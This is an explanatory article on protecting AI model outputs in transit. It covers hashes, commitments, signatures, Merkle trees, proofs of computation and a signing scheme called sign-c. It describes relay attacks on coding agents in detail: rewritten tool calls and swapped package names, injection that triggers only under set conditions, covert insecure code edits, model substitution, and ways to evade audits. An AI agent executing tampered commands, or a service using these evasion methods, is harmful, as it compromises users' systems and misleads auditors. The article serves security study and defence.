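# Output commitments and verifiable inference: checking that AI outputs were not altered between untrusted parties

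## The parties, the messages and the cryptographic tools

An output commitment is a short cryptographic value that lets anyone who holds it detect later changes to the text an AI model returned. Verifiable inference is a group of methods for checking that a particular model, run on a particular input, produced a particular output ("inference" means running a trained model). Both matter because an answer often passes through other companies' software on its way from the organisation that runs the model to the person who acts on the answer.

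The usual go-between is a relay, also called a router, gateway or proxy, which forwards requests from a user's software to the company running the model. People choose relays for lower prices, easier payment or access to models unavailable in their region, according to *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). OpenRouter, one of the biggest relays, reports over 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a month and more than 10 million users, as cited in *VeriRouter* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

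### A coding agent, a relay and an auditor

Suppose a developer at a company uses a coding agent, a program that sends a task to a language model, carries out the actions the model specifies, and returns the results to the model until the task is complete. The agent is the client. The developer has configured it with a relay's address instead of the model provider's, and asks it to repair a failing build.

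The agent sends the relay a request containing the model's name, the developer's instruction, some code and a list of tools the model may call. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine that follows. The relay checks the company's credentials, picks one of its own accounts with the provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. The provider runs the model and returns a response containing text for the developer and a tool call, which is a structured command for the agent to carry out. Here the command is to install a software package and rerun the tests. The relay passes the response back to the agent and counts the tokens for billing.

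The agent then sends the command to a tool server, a separate service that runs it in the company's test environment. The agent includes the result in its next request, which it sends through the same relay. A month later the company discovers that the package leaks data and hires an auditor to find out where the install command came from. The auditor trusts neither the provider nor the relay.

| Party | What it can read | What it can change |
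|---|---|---|
| Client (the agent) | Its own requests, responses as they reach it, tool results | Its requests and its own log |
| Relay | Every request and response in plain text, including tool results and any passwords in them | Instructions, choice of model, settings, the response and its tool calls, the reported model name and token count |
| Provider | The request as the relay forwarded it | Which model runs and how, the response, its own log |
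| Tool server | The commands the agent sends it | The results it returns |
| Auditor | Records that the others kept or published | Nothing in the original run |

The client cannot normally see what the relay forwards upstream. Wu and colleagues point out that when several relays handle a request in sequence, the final response may reveal a problem without showing which relay caused it. The auditor is in an even worse position, because each ordinary log comes from a party that could have edited it.

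### Encryption protects each hop

Both connections in the example use TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that secures ordinary web traffic. TLS encrypts data between two endpoints and lets them detect any alteration along the way, but only within a single connection. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024), an internet standard, notes that TLS cannot guarantee integrity from one end to the other when a path consists of several independent TLS connections, and gives this as a reason for signing messages separately.

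The agent's TLS connection ends at the relay. The relay decrypts the request, reads it, opens a second connection to the provider and encrypts the request again. The response makes the same trip in reverse. Someone tapping either connection learns almost nothing, but the relay sees the whole exchange in plain text and encrypts whatever it decides to send on. If it swaps the package name in the install command, the agent's TLS software still correctly confirms that the bytes arrived exactly as the relay sent them.

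The relay can read the customer's messages without breaking any encryption, because the customer has given it permission to read them in order to route them. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this permission also lets the relay alter messages, since the agent cannot check where a command came from. They cite a survey of 428 relays in which nine injected code into responses. They also distinguish the text of a response from its tool call. The agent's next action depends on the tool call, so a relay can change that action without changing any of the text the developer reads.

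Encrypting everything between provider and agent would prevent the relay from reading messages, so it could not do the routing that the customer is paying for. Relays also make legitimate changes, such as converting one provider's message format into another's. A usable check must therefore let the relay read the message but reveal any change to the parts that matter.

### Transit integrity and computation integrity

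The agent sends a request *x* and asks for model *M*. The provider sends a response *y*, and the agent receives a response *y′*. The auditor must establish two separate properties. Transit integrity means that the agent received the response the provider sent, or *y′ = y*. Computation integrity means that the provider's response is what the claimed model computes from the claimed input, or *y = M(x)*, where *M(x)* covers the settings and random choices the model uses to pick its words.

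Suppose the provider sells access to a large model but, at a busy hour, answers with a smaller and cheaper one without telling the customer. It signs the answer, and the relay delivers every byte intact. Transit integrity holds but computation integrity fails, and inspecting the delivery path cannot reveal the swap because it happened before delivery. *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a proposal for attaching signatures to model responses, states that the signature does not prove that a specific set of weights (the learned numbers that define a model) ran. If the signer is malicious, the signature proves only that this signer signed the response.

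The swapped package name is the opposite failure, in which the provider ran the right model honestly but the relay edited the result. Wu and colleagues note that verifying a model's execution does not by itself protect the answer from changes on the way to the user.

A relay can also tamper with the request, for example by adding a hidden instruction that changes *x* to *x′*. The provider then correctly computes *M(x′)* and the relay returns it unaltered, but it isn't the model's answer to what the developer asked. A useful record therefore has to commit to the request as well as the response.

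Research on dishonest relays tends to assume computation integrity. Yao and colleagues promise clients that an accepted response is the selected model's output, but they assume that providers are honest and do not collude with the relay. Xie and colleagues also assume an honest provider. This is a reasonable way to isolate the relay problem, but an auditor who distrusts the provider also needs evidence that the provider ran the computation correctly.

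### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns data of any length into a value of fixed length, called a hash or digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same hash, or to recover an unknown input from its hash except by guessing. Two messages that mean the same thing but differ by a space have different hashes, so the parties must agree on a standard form before hashing.

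A commitment is a short value that a party computes from some data to fix that data in advance. The party later opens the commitment by revealing the data and any secret random value used in the computation, which together are called the opening. Anyone who has the opening can recompute the commitment and check that it matches. A commitment is *binding* if the party cannot later produce different data that fits it, and *hiding* if nobody can learn the data from it before the party opens it.

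A plain hash is binding, but it hides the data only if the data is hard to guess. Suppose the agent asks the model whether a code change may go live, and the model answers either "approve" or "deny". The company publishes the hash of the answer so that nobody can rewrite it before the audit, but it wants to keep the answer private until then. An outsider can hash both words and see which result matches the published hash. OpenWallet Foundation Labs' *selective disclosure mechanics*, a page of developer documentation, describes the same attack on a person's age, where there are only 83 values to try between 18 and 100.

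The remedy is to hash the answer together with a random value, often called a salt. With a 128-bit random salt, there are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs for "approve" alone, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A machine testing a trillion of them each second would need roughly ten billion billion years to try them all. The company keeps the salt secret and gives it to the auditor along with the answer. The auditor can then check the pair by computing a single hash.

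*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell), a standard for revealing parts of a signed document, uses this construction. One example combines the salt `_26bc4LT-ac6q2KI6cBW5es` with the field name `family_name` and the value "Möbius", and the SHA-256 digest of the encoded result begins `X9yH0Ajrdm1O`. A reader who suspects that the name is Möbius cannot confirm it without the salt. The standard also requires a new salt for every item. If the company reused one, all its "approve" commitments would be identical, and opening one would reveal the others.

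A salted hash is binding and hiding against anyone with realistic computing power. Some other commitments keep one of these properties even against unlimited computing power, but no commitment can keep both. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every salt with every message. If only one message matched the commitment, the search would reveal it. If several matched, the committing party could run the same search and switch between them.

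### Signatures and nonces

A digital signature lets the recipient detect changes the relay makes to a response. Sending a hash alongside the response is not enough, because the relay can replace both. To sign responses, the provider generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. It hashes each response and uses the private key to compute a signature on that hash. Anyone with the response, the signature and the public key can check whether the signature matches the response. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes this check for a new message, even after seeing many genuine ones. The relay can still read a signed response, but if it edits the signed part, the check fails.

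Signatures also give an auditor better evidence than TLS does. TLS authenticates messages with secret keys that both ends share, so either end could have forged a saved session, which therefore proves little to an outsider. Only the provider can make the provider's signature, and an auditor can check it just as reliably a month later, as long as the public key came from somewhere other than the relay.

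An old signature still verifies, which makes another attack possible. On Monday the model reviews a code change and answers "approve", and the provider signs the answer. On Tuesday the agent submits a different change, and the relay returns Monday's answer with Monday's signature. If the signature covers only the word "approve", the signature will still verify.

The defence is a nonce, a value used only once. The agent picks a random nonce for Tuesday's request, and the provider includes it in the data it signs. Monday's signature covers a different nonce, so the agent can reject it. Guan uses a client-supplied nonce and notes that it helps only if the client also enforces freshness, for example by tracking which nonces it has already used. Unlike a salt, this nonce does not need to be secret.

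### Merkle trees

An agent's run leaves many records, and the auditor may need only one of them. With a single hash of the whole file, the company would have to hand over every record for the auditor to check one. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, lets the auditor check one record without seeing the others. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies one for public logs of website certificates, and the same structure works for any records.

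In an example with eight records from the coding agent's run, the company hashes each record to get *h1* to *h8*. It then hashes neighbouring pairs together, then pairs of those results, until one value remains. The company publishes this value, called the root, on the day of the run.

```
                     root
                /            \
           h1234              h5678
          /     \            /     \
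       h12       h34      h56       h78
       / \       / \      / \       / \
     h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6   h7   h8
```

Let record 4 be the response with the install command. A month later the company gives the auditor that record and three hashes: *h3*, *h12* and *h5678*. The auditor

1. hashes record 4 to get *h4*;
2. hashes *h3* and *h4* together to get *h34*;
3. hashes *h12* and *h34* together to get *h1234*;
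4. hashes *h1234* and *h5678* together and compares the result with the published root.

If they match, record 4 was among the eight records when the company published the root. Any other text in its place would give a different value at the last step. The evidence consists of three 32-byte hashes, or 96 bytes, and doubling the number of records adds only one hash. A tree over 1,048,576 records needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

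Laurie and colleagues put a 0 byte in front of each record before hashing it and a 1 byte in front of each pair of hashes. Without these markers, someone could take the two hashes under an inner node and pass them off as a record. To keep records private, each one also needs its own salt before it goes into the tree. Otherwise, the auditor in the example, who receives *h3*, could use the guessing attack to recover record 3 if it is just the word "approve".

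### What a proof of computation promises

None of these tools can detect a provider swapping in a cheaper model, because they protect data only after somebody has produced it. In a proof of computation, one party, the prover, produces evidence that a statement about the calculation is true, and another, the verifier, checks that evidence, ideally with far less work than redoing the calculation.

For the coding agent, the provider is the prover. It first publishes a weight commitment, which commits it to one exact set of model weights. For each response, it then proves a statement of the form "I know weights that open the published commitment, and the model with those weights turns this request into this response." The commitment, the request and the response are public, while the weights and the salt stay private. Without the commitment, the provider could satisfy the statement with any weights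 it liked, including ones built to give a chosen answer.

Such a proof offers up to three guarantees. *Completeness* means that the verifier accepts a true statement if the prover follows the procedure, so an honest provider is not falsely flagged. *Soundness* means that the verifier accepts a false statement only with a stated tiny probability, however the prover tries to cheat. Yao and colleagues ask for a stronger form, knowledge soundness, under which a prover who convinces the verifier must possess the private data. *Zero knowledge* means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. A provider can therefore prove which model it ran without publishing the weights, although outsiders may still learn something from the responses.

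The guarantees apply only to the exact request and response in the statement. If the relay has changed the install command, the provider's proof about the original response is still valid, so knowing that a valid proof exists does not protect the agent. The agent has to run the check on the request it sent and the response it received.

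## How AI responses are altered on the way, and why reading them does not reveal it

Relays have already made edits like the one in the coding agent's install command. The survey of 428 relays that Luo and colleagues cite comes from *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026). It covered 28 paid relays, bought through Taobao, Xianyu and Shopify-hosted shops, and 400 free ones collected from public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones injected malicious code into tool calls.

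### A test of 428 relays

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes how the researchers tested each relay. They opened an account with it and connected a coding agent running in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a harmful command can do little damage. The agent worked on tasks that call for shell commands, package installs and file edits. The researchers ran every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A second agent then classified the suspicious cases. They counted a relay as malicious only if it had turned a tool call into a command or package under an attacker's control, which excluded harmless reformatting.

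The researchers also sent bait through the relays. Someone used cloud credentials after they passed through 17 of the free relays, and someone emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet that held less than $50.

Liu and colleagues describe two basic attacks. A relay can rewrite a tool call, or it can leave everything unchanged and copy the secrets that pass through it. They also describe two refinements of the rewriting attack. In one, the relay changes only the name of a software package, so the command still installs from a source the company trusts. In the other, the relay rewrites nothing until some condition is met.

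Two of the nine malicious relays used such conditions. One injected code only after 50 requests. The other did so only when the agent was running commands without asking for approval, and only on projects written in Rust or Go. A customer who tried either relay with ten requests would have seen nothing wrong. Other relays in the sample may have had conditions that the researchers' tests never met, so nine is a minimum.

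It is a minimum for an unusual sample, though. *The Cost of Proxies* (2026), another commentary on the study, points out that the relays came from grey markets, where trouble is most likely, and that the result does not carry over to established commercial services. The paid group also had only 28 relays. Even if they were a random sample, one malicious relay among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. The credential thefts are hard to attribute because any relay in a chain could have been responsible.

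Chains of relays also put customers of honest relays at risk. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other operators sent their customers' traffic through them. The decoys received 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex, containing 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running commands without approval, so a rewritten command would have run immediately.

### Checks the client can make alone

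The client could inspect each tool call before running it. Liu and colleagues tested four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, and none checked whether a response had changed on the way. The researchers then measured three defences that a client can add without help from a provider or relay, and *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives the results.

| Defence | Rewritten commands | Swapped packages | Conditional attacks | False alarms |
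|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |
| Local log | Recorded only | Recorded only | Recorded only | None |

The policy gate blocks any shell command that downloads from a site or installs a package that isn't on the company's approved lists. It stopped all 1,000 attacks in the test and wrongly blocked about 10 of 1,000 harmless commands. But an attacker who knew about the gate and used only approved sites and packages got through every time. Attackers can often reach the same goal within those limits.

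Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features, such as risky patterns in a shell command. It can't compare the call with the original, so it can detect only changes that make the call look suspicious. When the researchers tuned it to flag only 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of rewritten commands and almost none of the swapped packages.

The log stores each request and response with a hash, at about 1.26 KB per entry. After an incident, it can be used to identify which sessions went through a particular relay, but it does not block anything. In the running example, the auditor could use it to confirm that the install command reached the agent through the relay, but not to determine whether the model or the relay wrote the command, because the agent never received the provider's version.

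The researchers used scripts to generate the commands behind all these percentages. The 100% and the 1.0% therefore measure how well the gate's rules fitted that synthetic data, and a real company's commands could give quite different rates. Xie and colleagues, whose own proposal (AEGIS) puts the relay inside isolated hardware, conclude from the study that an attacker can evade each of the three.

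### Rewritten code that passes its tests

The attacks above leave a strange command or package that someone could find. Luo and colleagues tested a subtler edit, in which the relay makes the model's code less secure but keeps it working.

The experiment ran on new-api, a widely used open-source relay program, with five models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. After the model produced an unaltered response, the relay changed one field that determines what the agent does. It then sent the edited draft back to the same model with an instruction to rewrite only the surrounding text. The response that reached the agent was therefore consistent in style and mostly written by the real model.

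The tasks came from two collections, SWE-bench and APPS. SWE-bench contains real bug reports from open-source projects, and the researchers used the ones for Django, a framework for building websites. Twelve of 18 Django bugs allowed a workable edit, which gave 60 instances across the five models. The researchers also took 100 programming problems per model from APPS. Each task had public tests, which a developer would see, and a hidden security test, which showed whether the relay had succeeded.

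| Condition | Django: public tests passed | Django: security test failed | APPS: public tests passed | APPS: security test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Prompt injection | 47.7% | 21.6% | 50.6% | 16.6% |
| Relay rewrites the request | 53.3% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Relay rewrites the response | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% |

Prompt injection, included for comparison, means hiding malicious instructions in text the model reads. The figures here come from the paper's results table. The paper's body text gives different values for two baselines: 61.0% for the pass rate on Django without an attack, and 12.4% for prompt injection on APPS.

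The two headline results have different denominators. The 99.7% on APPS is a share of the solutions that passed their public tests; as a share of all tasks, it is 72.6%. The 69.0% on Django is a share of all instances the relay edited, including those whose public tests failed. Only 51.7% passed, so between 20.7% and 51.7% of the Django instances combined passing tests with a hidden weakness. That is still a serious result, but weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

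When the attack worked, the developer saw passing tests, a report from the agent that it had verified the fix, and an ordinary-looking list of changes. Luo and colleagues found the same signals in honest runs. In one case, Claude Code was asked to make a one-line Django fix. The relay changed a different line so the website would display untrusted text without making it safe, which lets an attacker run scripts in visitors' browsers. All the unit tests passed because none covered that behaviour.

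A careful reviewer could have found the changed line. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor tuned to each project could catch some of the edits by inspecting them. The best automatic detector they tried, a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, caught only 30% of the edits on APPS and 9% on Django at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

A reviewer or detector can sometimes identify dangerous code but cannot determine who wrote it. Models write insecure code even when nobody tampers with their output, as the 10.5% in the first row shows, so an insecure line does not prove tampering. Safety training does not help either, because the relay alters the response after the model has finished. Luo and colleagues therefore propose a scheme called sign-c, in which the provider signs the tool call.

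### Substituted models and extra tokens

A relay can also leave the text alone and cheat on the service it sells. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the rest charged the same or more. The researchers chose questions that the official model usually answered correctly and at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. They asked each service 25 such questions, five times each, and compared its accuracy with that of the official service.

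Seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others differed from the official service on at least one model. With so few relays, the difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but some individual relays differed from the official service by too much for chance to explain. At one cheap relay, "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official version.

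A smaller model behind the relay would explain such a gap, but so could changed settings or extra instructions that the relay added. The results also changed when the researchers retested 35 relay-model combinations after 11 to 18 days. Five were no longer flagged and two were newly flagged. Some of the changes involved small differences near the threshold, but one relay that had matched the official Astra in the first round fell about 25 percentage points behind it in the second.

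Wu and colleagues also screened 3,332 responses to coding and setup requests and confirmed no cases of injected content. This is compatible with the survey of 428 relays, because Wu and colleagues selected relays with English interfaces and card payment, sent single requests without planted credentials, and never ran the tool calls. These tests would not have triggered a relay set to inject content only during a long session of unapproved commands. Four relays returned a total of 30 tool calls when the request explicitly disabled them, but none did so in the second round.

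In the billing checks, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. For one question, the official count was 36 tokens, while three relays reported about 4,400. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the relays had added a long hidden instruction to the request or just inflated the number.

They could check account balances at six relays, and the charges there matched the reported tokens to the cent. One of those six was among the five with large surpluses, so its customers paid for the extra tokens. That relay billed most of the surplus at a lower rate for stored ("cached") text, but at its own rates the input for the 36-token question still cost about 17 times what 36 tokens would have cost. A customer who checked the bill against the advertised prices would have found no error.

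### Statistical tests of a model's outputs

Language models generate text partly at random, so even an honest provider rarely returns the same answer twice, and a single unexpected response is weak evidence of substitution. Several groups have developed tests that compare many responses without requiring access to the service's inner workings.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare a set of responses from a trusted copy of the model with a set from the service under test, using the same prompts and settings. They measure the similarity of two responses to the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token. From these counts they compute a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

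MMD = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the tested set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Suppose responses are 50 tokens long. On average, two responses from the trusted model match at 12 positions, two from the service also match at 12, and a response from the trusted model matches one from the service at only 9. The distance between the two sets is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. It would be close to zero if both sets came from the same model.

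To check whether a distance of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can randomly shuffle the responses between the two sets and recompute the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the service runs the claimed model with the claimed settings. An honest service would fail this test about 5% of the time.

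Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They had quantised some, storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, and had made others leave a statistical watermark in their text. With 25 prompts and about ten responses to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, at less than $1 per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

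In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got much worse results with the same kind of test on smaller models. When the provider served a quantised version, the test usually detected it about 5% of the time, no better than the false-alarm rate, and always less than 20%. They also trained classifiers to tell the text of original models from that of quantised ones, but these were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. Asking a model what it is does not help much either. The models they tested could name their family but not reliably their size, and an added instruction could usually make them claim to be something else.

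Cai and colleagues describe two ways for a dishonest provider to evade tests, and a relay could use both. It can send only some requests to the cheaper model, which dilutes the evidence, or it can send any request that resembles an audit to the real model. Better statistics can help with the first method but not the second, because the auditor's sample is then entirely genuine.

### Detecting partial substitution

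*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) addresses partial substitution with a method called IRIS, which requests random digits or strings from the service. Language models are bad at producing random output, and each has its own biases, so even short answers can identify the model. IRIS learns the claimed model's biases from a trusted source, then counts "tells", responses from the service that would be unusual for that model.

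Suppose the relay sends a fraction *ε* of requests to a substitute, the substitute produces a tell with probability *q*, and the real model almost never does. The chance of seeing no tell in *m* requests is (1 − *εq*)^*m*. To keep the chance of missing the substitution below *δ*, the auditor needs about

*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

requests. If the relay substitutes 30% of requests and half the substitute's answers are tells, 20 requests give a 95% chance of catching it. If it substitutes only 5%, the auditor needs 120. That is affordable, but it depends on the two models having clearly different habits. For similar models the number grows with 1/*ε*², so the same drop from 30% to 5% multiplies the requests by 36 instead of 6.

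Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on mixtures of real responses from 17 models available through OpenRouter. Of the 272 pairs of claimed model and substitute, 218 were different enough to test. The other 54 included pairs from the same model family, such as GPT-4 or Qwen3. With 80 requests and 30% substitution, IRIS detected the mixture 85% of the time on average and raised a false alarm 1.7% of the time.

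A relay operator who wants to substitute a cheaper model unnoticed would naturally choose a close relative of the original. Wu and colleagues used accuracy questions to detect substitution in simulations where another model replaced GPT-6 Astra in a quarter of responses. They always detected Claude Haiku 4.5, but they detected GPT-6 Luna, a closer relative of Astra, only 4% of the time.

A positive result also needs careful interpretation. Zhang and colleagues compared companies hosting the same openly released model and could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. They attribute the differences to quantisation and to variations in the low-level software that runs the model, so all these companies may have been serving the model they advertised, at least in name.

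### Responses regenerated by the real model

The tests above check whether output came from the wrong model. In the rewriting attack that Luo and colleagues built, the right model writes almost everything, including the text it regenerates around the relay's edit. They applied Gao and colleagues' test to their tampered runs. When the relay rewrote the request, the test detected a difference in 90.0% of runs, because the model was answering a different prompt and its whole response changed. When the relay rewrote the response and the model regenerated the rest, the test detected a difference in 54.2% of runs.

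Luo and colleagues' own results contradict their claim that such responses are statistically indistinguishable from honest ones. A test that could not detect the edits at all would have rejected about 5% of runs, and theirs rejected more. Regeneration makes the test much weaker but does not defeat it. It also roughly doubles the tokens used on each edited turn, which could expose the relay to anyone with a reliable token count. In the running example, the client has only the count the relay reports.

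*AgentProv* (2026) might do better because it applies the same kind of comparison to the tools a model chooses, which is the part of the response that an agent acts on. But it still compares frequencies over many requests. *DiFR* (2025) notes that equality tests check whether outputs are consistent with a model's distribution, and one altered response can be consistent with it. The auditor in the example has to explain a single install command from a month ago. A test run today samples the relay's present behaviour, and a relay that edits only install commands would return every random string unchanged.

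## Signing a response where it is produced

If the provider signs each tool call before the relay receives it, the agent can check whether the provider sent the command and no longer has to judge whether it looks suspicious. In sign-c, Luo and colleagues do this by adding two pieces of software, without changing the agent or the model. A gateway runs on the provider's side, in front of the model, and a small program called a shim runs beside the agent. Requests go from the agent through the shim, the relay and the gateway to the model, and responses return along the same path.

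### How sign-c works

Each exchange has five steps:

1. The shim signs the agent's request and sends it through the relay.
2. The gateway checks that signature. If the relay has changed the request, the gateway rejects it. Otherwise the model runs.
3. The gateway reduces the response to the parts that determine what the agent does next. These are the tool calls, in order, and the finish reason, a field that records why the model stopped. Each tool call consists of an identifier, a tool name and arguments.
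4. The gateway puts these parts into a standard form, hashes them, combines the hash with three other values and signs the result.
5. The shim recomputes all four values from the request it sent and the response it received. It passes the response to the agent only if they match the signed values and the signature is valid.

The signed values are

*b* = (*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q*)), *H*(κ(*c*)))

where

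- *s* identifies the session, one continuous run of the agent;
- *t* is the number of the turn within that session;
- *q* is the request;
- *c* is the part of the response that the agent acts on, meaning the tool calls and finish reason;
- κ (kappa) is the function that puts data into the standard, or canonical, form;
- *H* is a hash function.

The shim knows the request *q′* that it sent and the tool calls *c′* that arrived. It accepts the response only if the gateway's signature σ on *b* is valid under the gateway's public key *pk*, and *b* = (*s*, *t*, *H*(κ(*q′*)), *H*(κ(*c′*))). The shim needs the second check because a valid signature shows only that the provider signed *b* at some point, not that *b* belongs to this request and this response.

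Luo and colleagues specify κ for responses but not for requests. To stop a relay from adding a hidden instruction, κ(*q*) has to keep everything that affects the answer, including the messages, the list of tools and the model's settings.

### One tool call, three deliveries

Suppose that in turn 4 of session 81 the model returns this call:

```
{"id": "call_7", "name": "run_shell",
 "arguments": {"command": "pip install requests && pytest",
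               "timeout": 120}}
```

It installs a common Python package and reruns the tests. The gateway signs session 81, turn 4, the request hash *Q4* and the response hash *C4*. The table shows what the shim computes in three cases.

| What the relay does | Session | Turn | Request hash | Response hash | Shim's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts "timeout" before "command" | 81 | 4 | *Q4* | *C4* | Accept |
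| Changes `requests` to `reqeusts` | 81 | 4 | *Q4* | Not *C4* | Reject |
| Returns this response again in turn 9 | 81 | 9 | *Q9* | *C4* | Reject |

Reordering the fields changes the bytes but not the command. The canonical form puts the fields back into a fixed order, so the hash stays the same.

The misspelled package is an example from *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. A developer could easily miss the swapped letters, but they change the hash completely. The relay would need the gateway's private key to sign the new hash.

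In the replay, the signature is genuine but covers turn 4 and its request, while the shim is waiting for an answer to turn 9. The turn number is needed as well as the request hash because an agent may send the same request twice. The session identifier lets the shim detect replays from other runs, provided that it never repeats.

The company can also store the request, the response and the signature so the auditor can repeat the check a month later. If the install command passes the check, the relay did not write it.

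### Canonical forms

A relay normally decodes the provider's JSON, the text format that carries most of these messages, and writes it out again, which can change the field order and spacing. A signature on the raw bytes then fails verification even though nobody has tampered with the response.

Luo and colleagues tested signatures that covered different parts of a response, using 439 pairs of original and altered responses from the APPS programming tasks. A signature on the raw bytes rejected legitimate responses if the relay reordered even one field. A signature on both the tool call and the model's prose rejected every reformatted response. A signature that left out the tool call detected none of the tampering.

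Another way to avoid false rejections is to forbid reformatting. Agentic Portal's *Message Signatures*, a documentation page for the commerce protocol UCP, specifies that the signature covers a hash of the raw message body and that intermediaries must not rewrite the JSON. That rule would exclude relays that translate between providers' formats.

Translation makes the canonical form harder to define. For example, OpenAI's format stores a tool's arguments as a string containing JSON, while Anthropic's stores them as a JSON object. A general rule for sorting JSON fields does not sort those inside a string, so κ has to handle both formats. Luo and colleagues designed κ to match both, but they did not test it on traffic that a relay had translated between them.

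A canonical form can also allow ambiguous messages. Suppose the relay sends a tool call with two "command" fields, the first harmless and the second malicious. If the shim reads the first and the agent reads the second, the shim approves the harmless command and the agent runs the malicious one. Guan's AEX, which also signs canonical JSON, prevents this by requiring every field name in an object to be unique.

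### Stripped signatures and pinned keys

A relay that cannot forge a signature can still delete it, making the response look like one from a provider that never signs. *llm_sign*, an open-source library for signing model responses, has a mode for clients that accept both signed and unsigned responses, and it reports whether a signature was present. A client that ran unsigned tool calls in this mode would have no protection, because any relay that tampered with a response could also remove the signature.

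The client therefore has to know in advance to expect a signature. In sign-c, the shim pins each route before any traffic arrives, which means it stores the provider's public key and the fact that the provider signs every response. If a response on a pinned route has no signature, the shim treats this as an error and discards the response.

The pinned key must not come through the relay. If the shim can reach the provider directly, it downloads the key from the provider's own domain over TLS. If all traffic must pass through the relay, the key comes inside the shim's signed installation package, much as browsers ship with a list of sites they contact only over encrypted connections. Neither method helps if the relay's operator also supplies the shim, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. The key should not travel inside the message either, which is one of the distribution methods proposed in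 *HTTP Signature Keys* (Hardt and Meunier, 2026), because here a relay could replace the key and the signature together.

With a pinned key, the relay can still refuse to forward messages, but the client notices that. It can also send the request to a different model. If that model belongs to another provider, the signature check fails because the key is wrong. If the relay swaps a provider's large model for the same provider's small one, the shim catches the swap only if each model has its own key or κ(*q*) covers the model name in the request, because the signed values do not include the reported model name.

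### Test results

Luo and colleagues tested sign-c with Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks in which an attacker tries to divert the agent from the task. The relay rewrote tool calls as it did in their coding experiments.

| Tasks | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, sign-c | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, sign-c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
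| Banking | 81.2% | 0% | 81.2% | 75.0% |
| Office work | 49.5% | 0% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Slack | 96.2% | 0% | 95.2% | 76.2% |
| Travel | 71.4% | 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Average | 74.6% | 0% | 87.2% | 80.9% |

The zeros are expected because the relay has no signing key, and they show that the software works as intended. With four agent-side defences that do not check signatures, average attack success ranged from 45.6% to 52.9%, and the agent completed between 37.9% and 71.9% of its tasks.

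The paper does not explain the drop on the Slack tasks. The percentages correspond to 20 and 16 completed tasks out of 21, and a difference of four tasks in a single run could be chance. The researchers measured task completion in the same runs as the attacks, so rejected responses may also have interrupted some tasks.

False rejections of honest responses are a less likely cause, because the shim produced none in 694 AgentDojo responses. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, or roughly one in 230 responses, so a long agent session could still include one. The test covered only reordered fields and changed spacing on one relay program, not streaming, where the provider sends a response in small pieces and software along the way may regroup them.

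The median added time was 2.97 milliseconds per call, or 0.0167% of the model's median response time of 17.8 seconds. For a one-second response it would be about 0.3%. Signing at the gateway accounted for 1.96 milliseconds, although calculating the signature takes only 0.057 milliseconds. Luo and colleagues ran the gateway themselves on the new-api relay program. In real use the provider would have to run the gateway, because otherwise the relay would be signing its own edits.

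### The unsigned parts of a response

The sign-c signature does not cover the text that the developer reads, the reported model name or the token count. A relay could still inflate the bill, rewrite the model's explanation to describe a dangerous command as safe, or add a command for the developer to copy. Some agents run code from the body of an answer instead of using structured tool calls, and sign-c does not protect them unless its designers extend κ to cover that text.

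Edited text can also affect later tool calls. Agents usually resend the whole conversation with each request. If the relay changes the model's explanation in turn 4, the agent includes the changed version in its turn 5 request, and the shim signs that request. The model then treats the changed text as its own earlier answer, and the provider signs whatever tool call follows.

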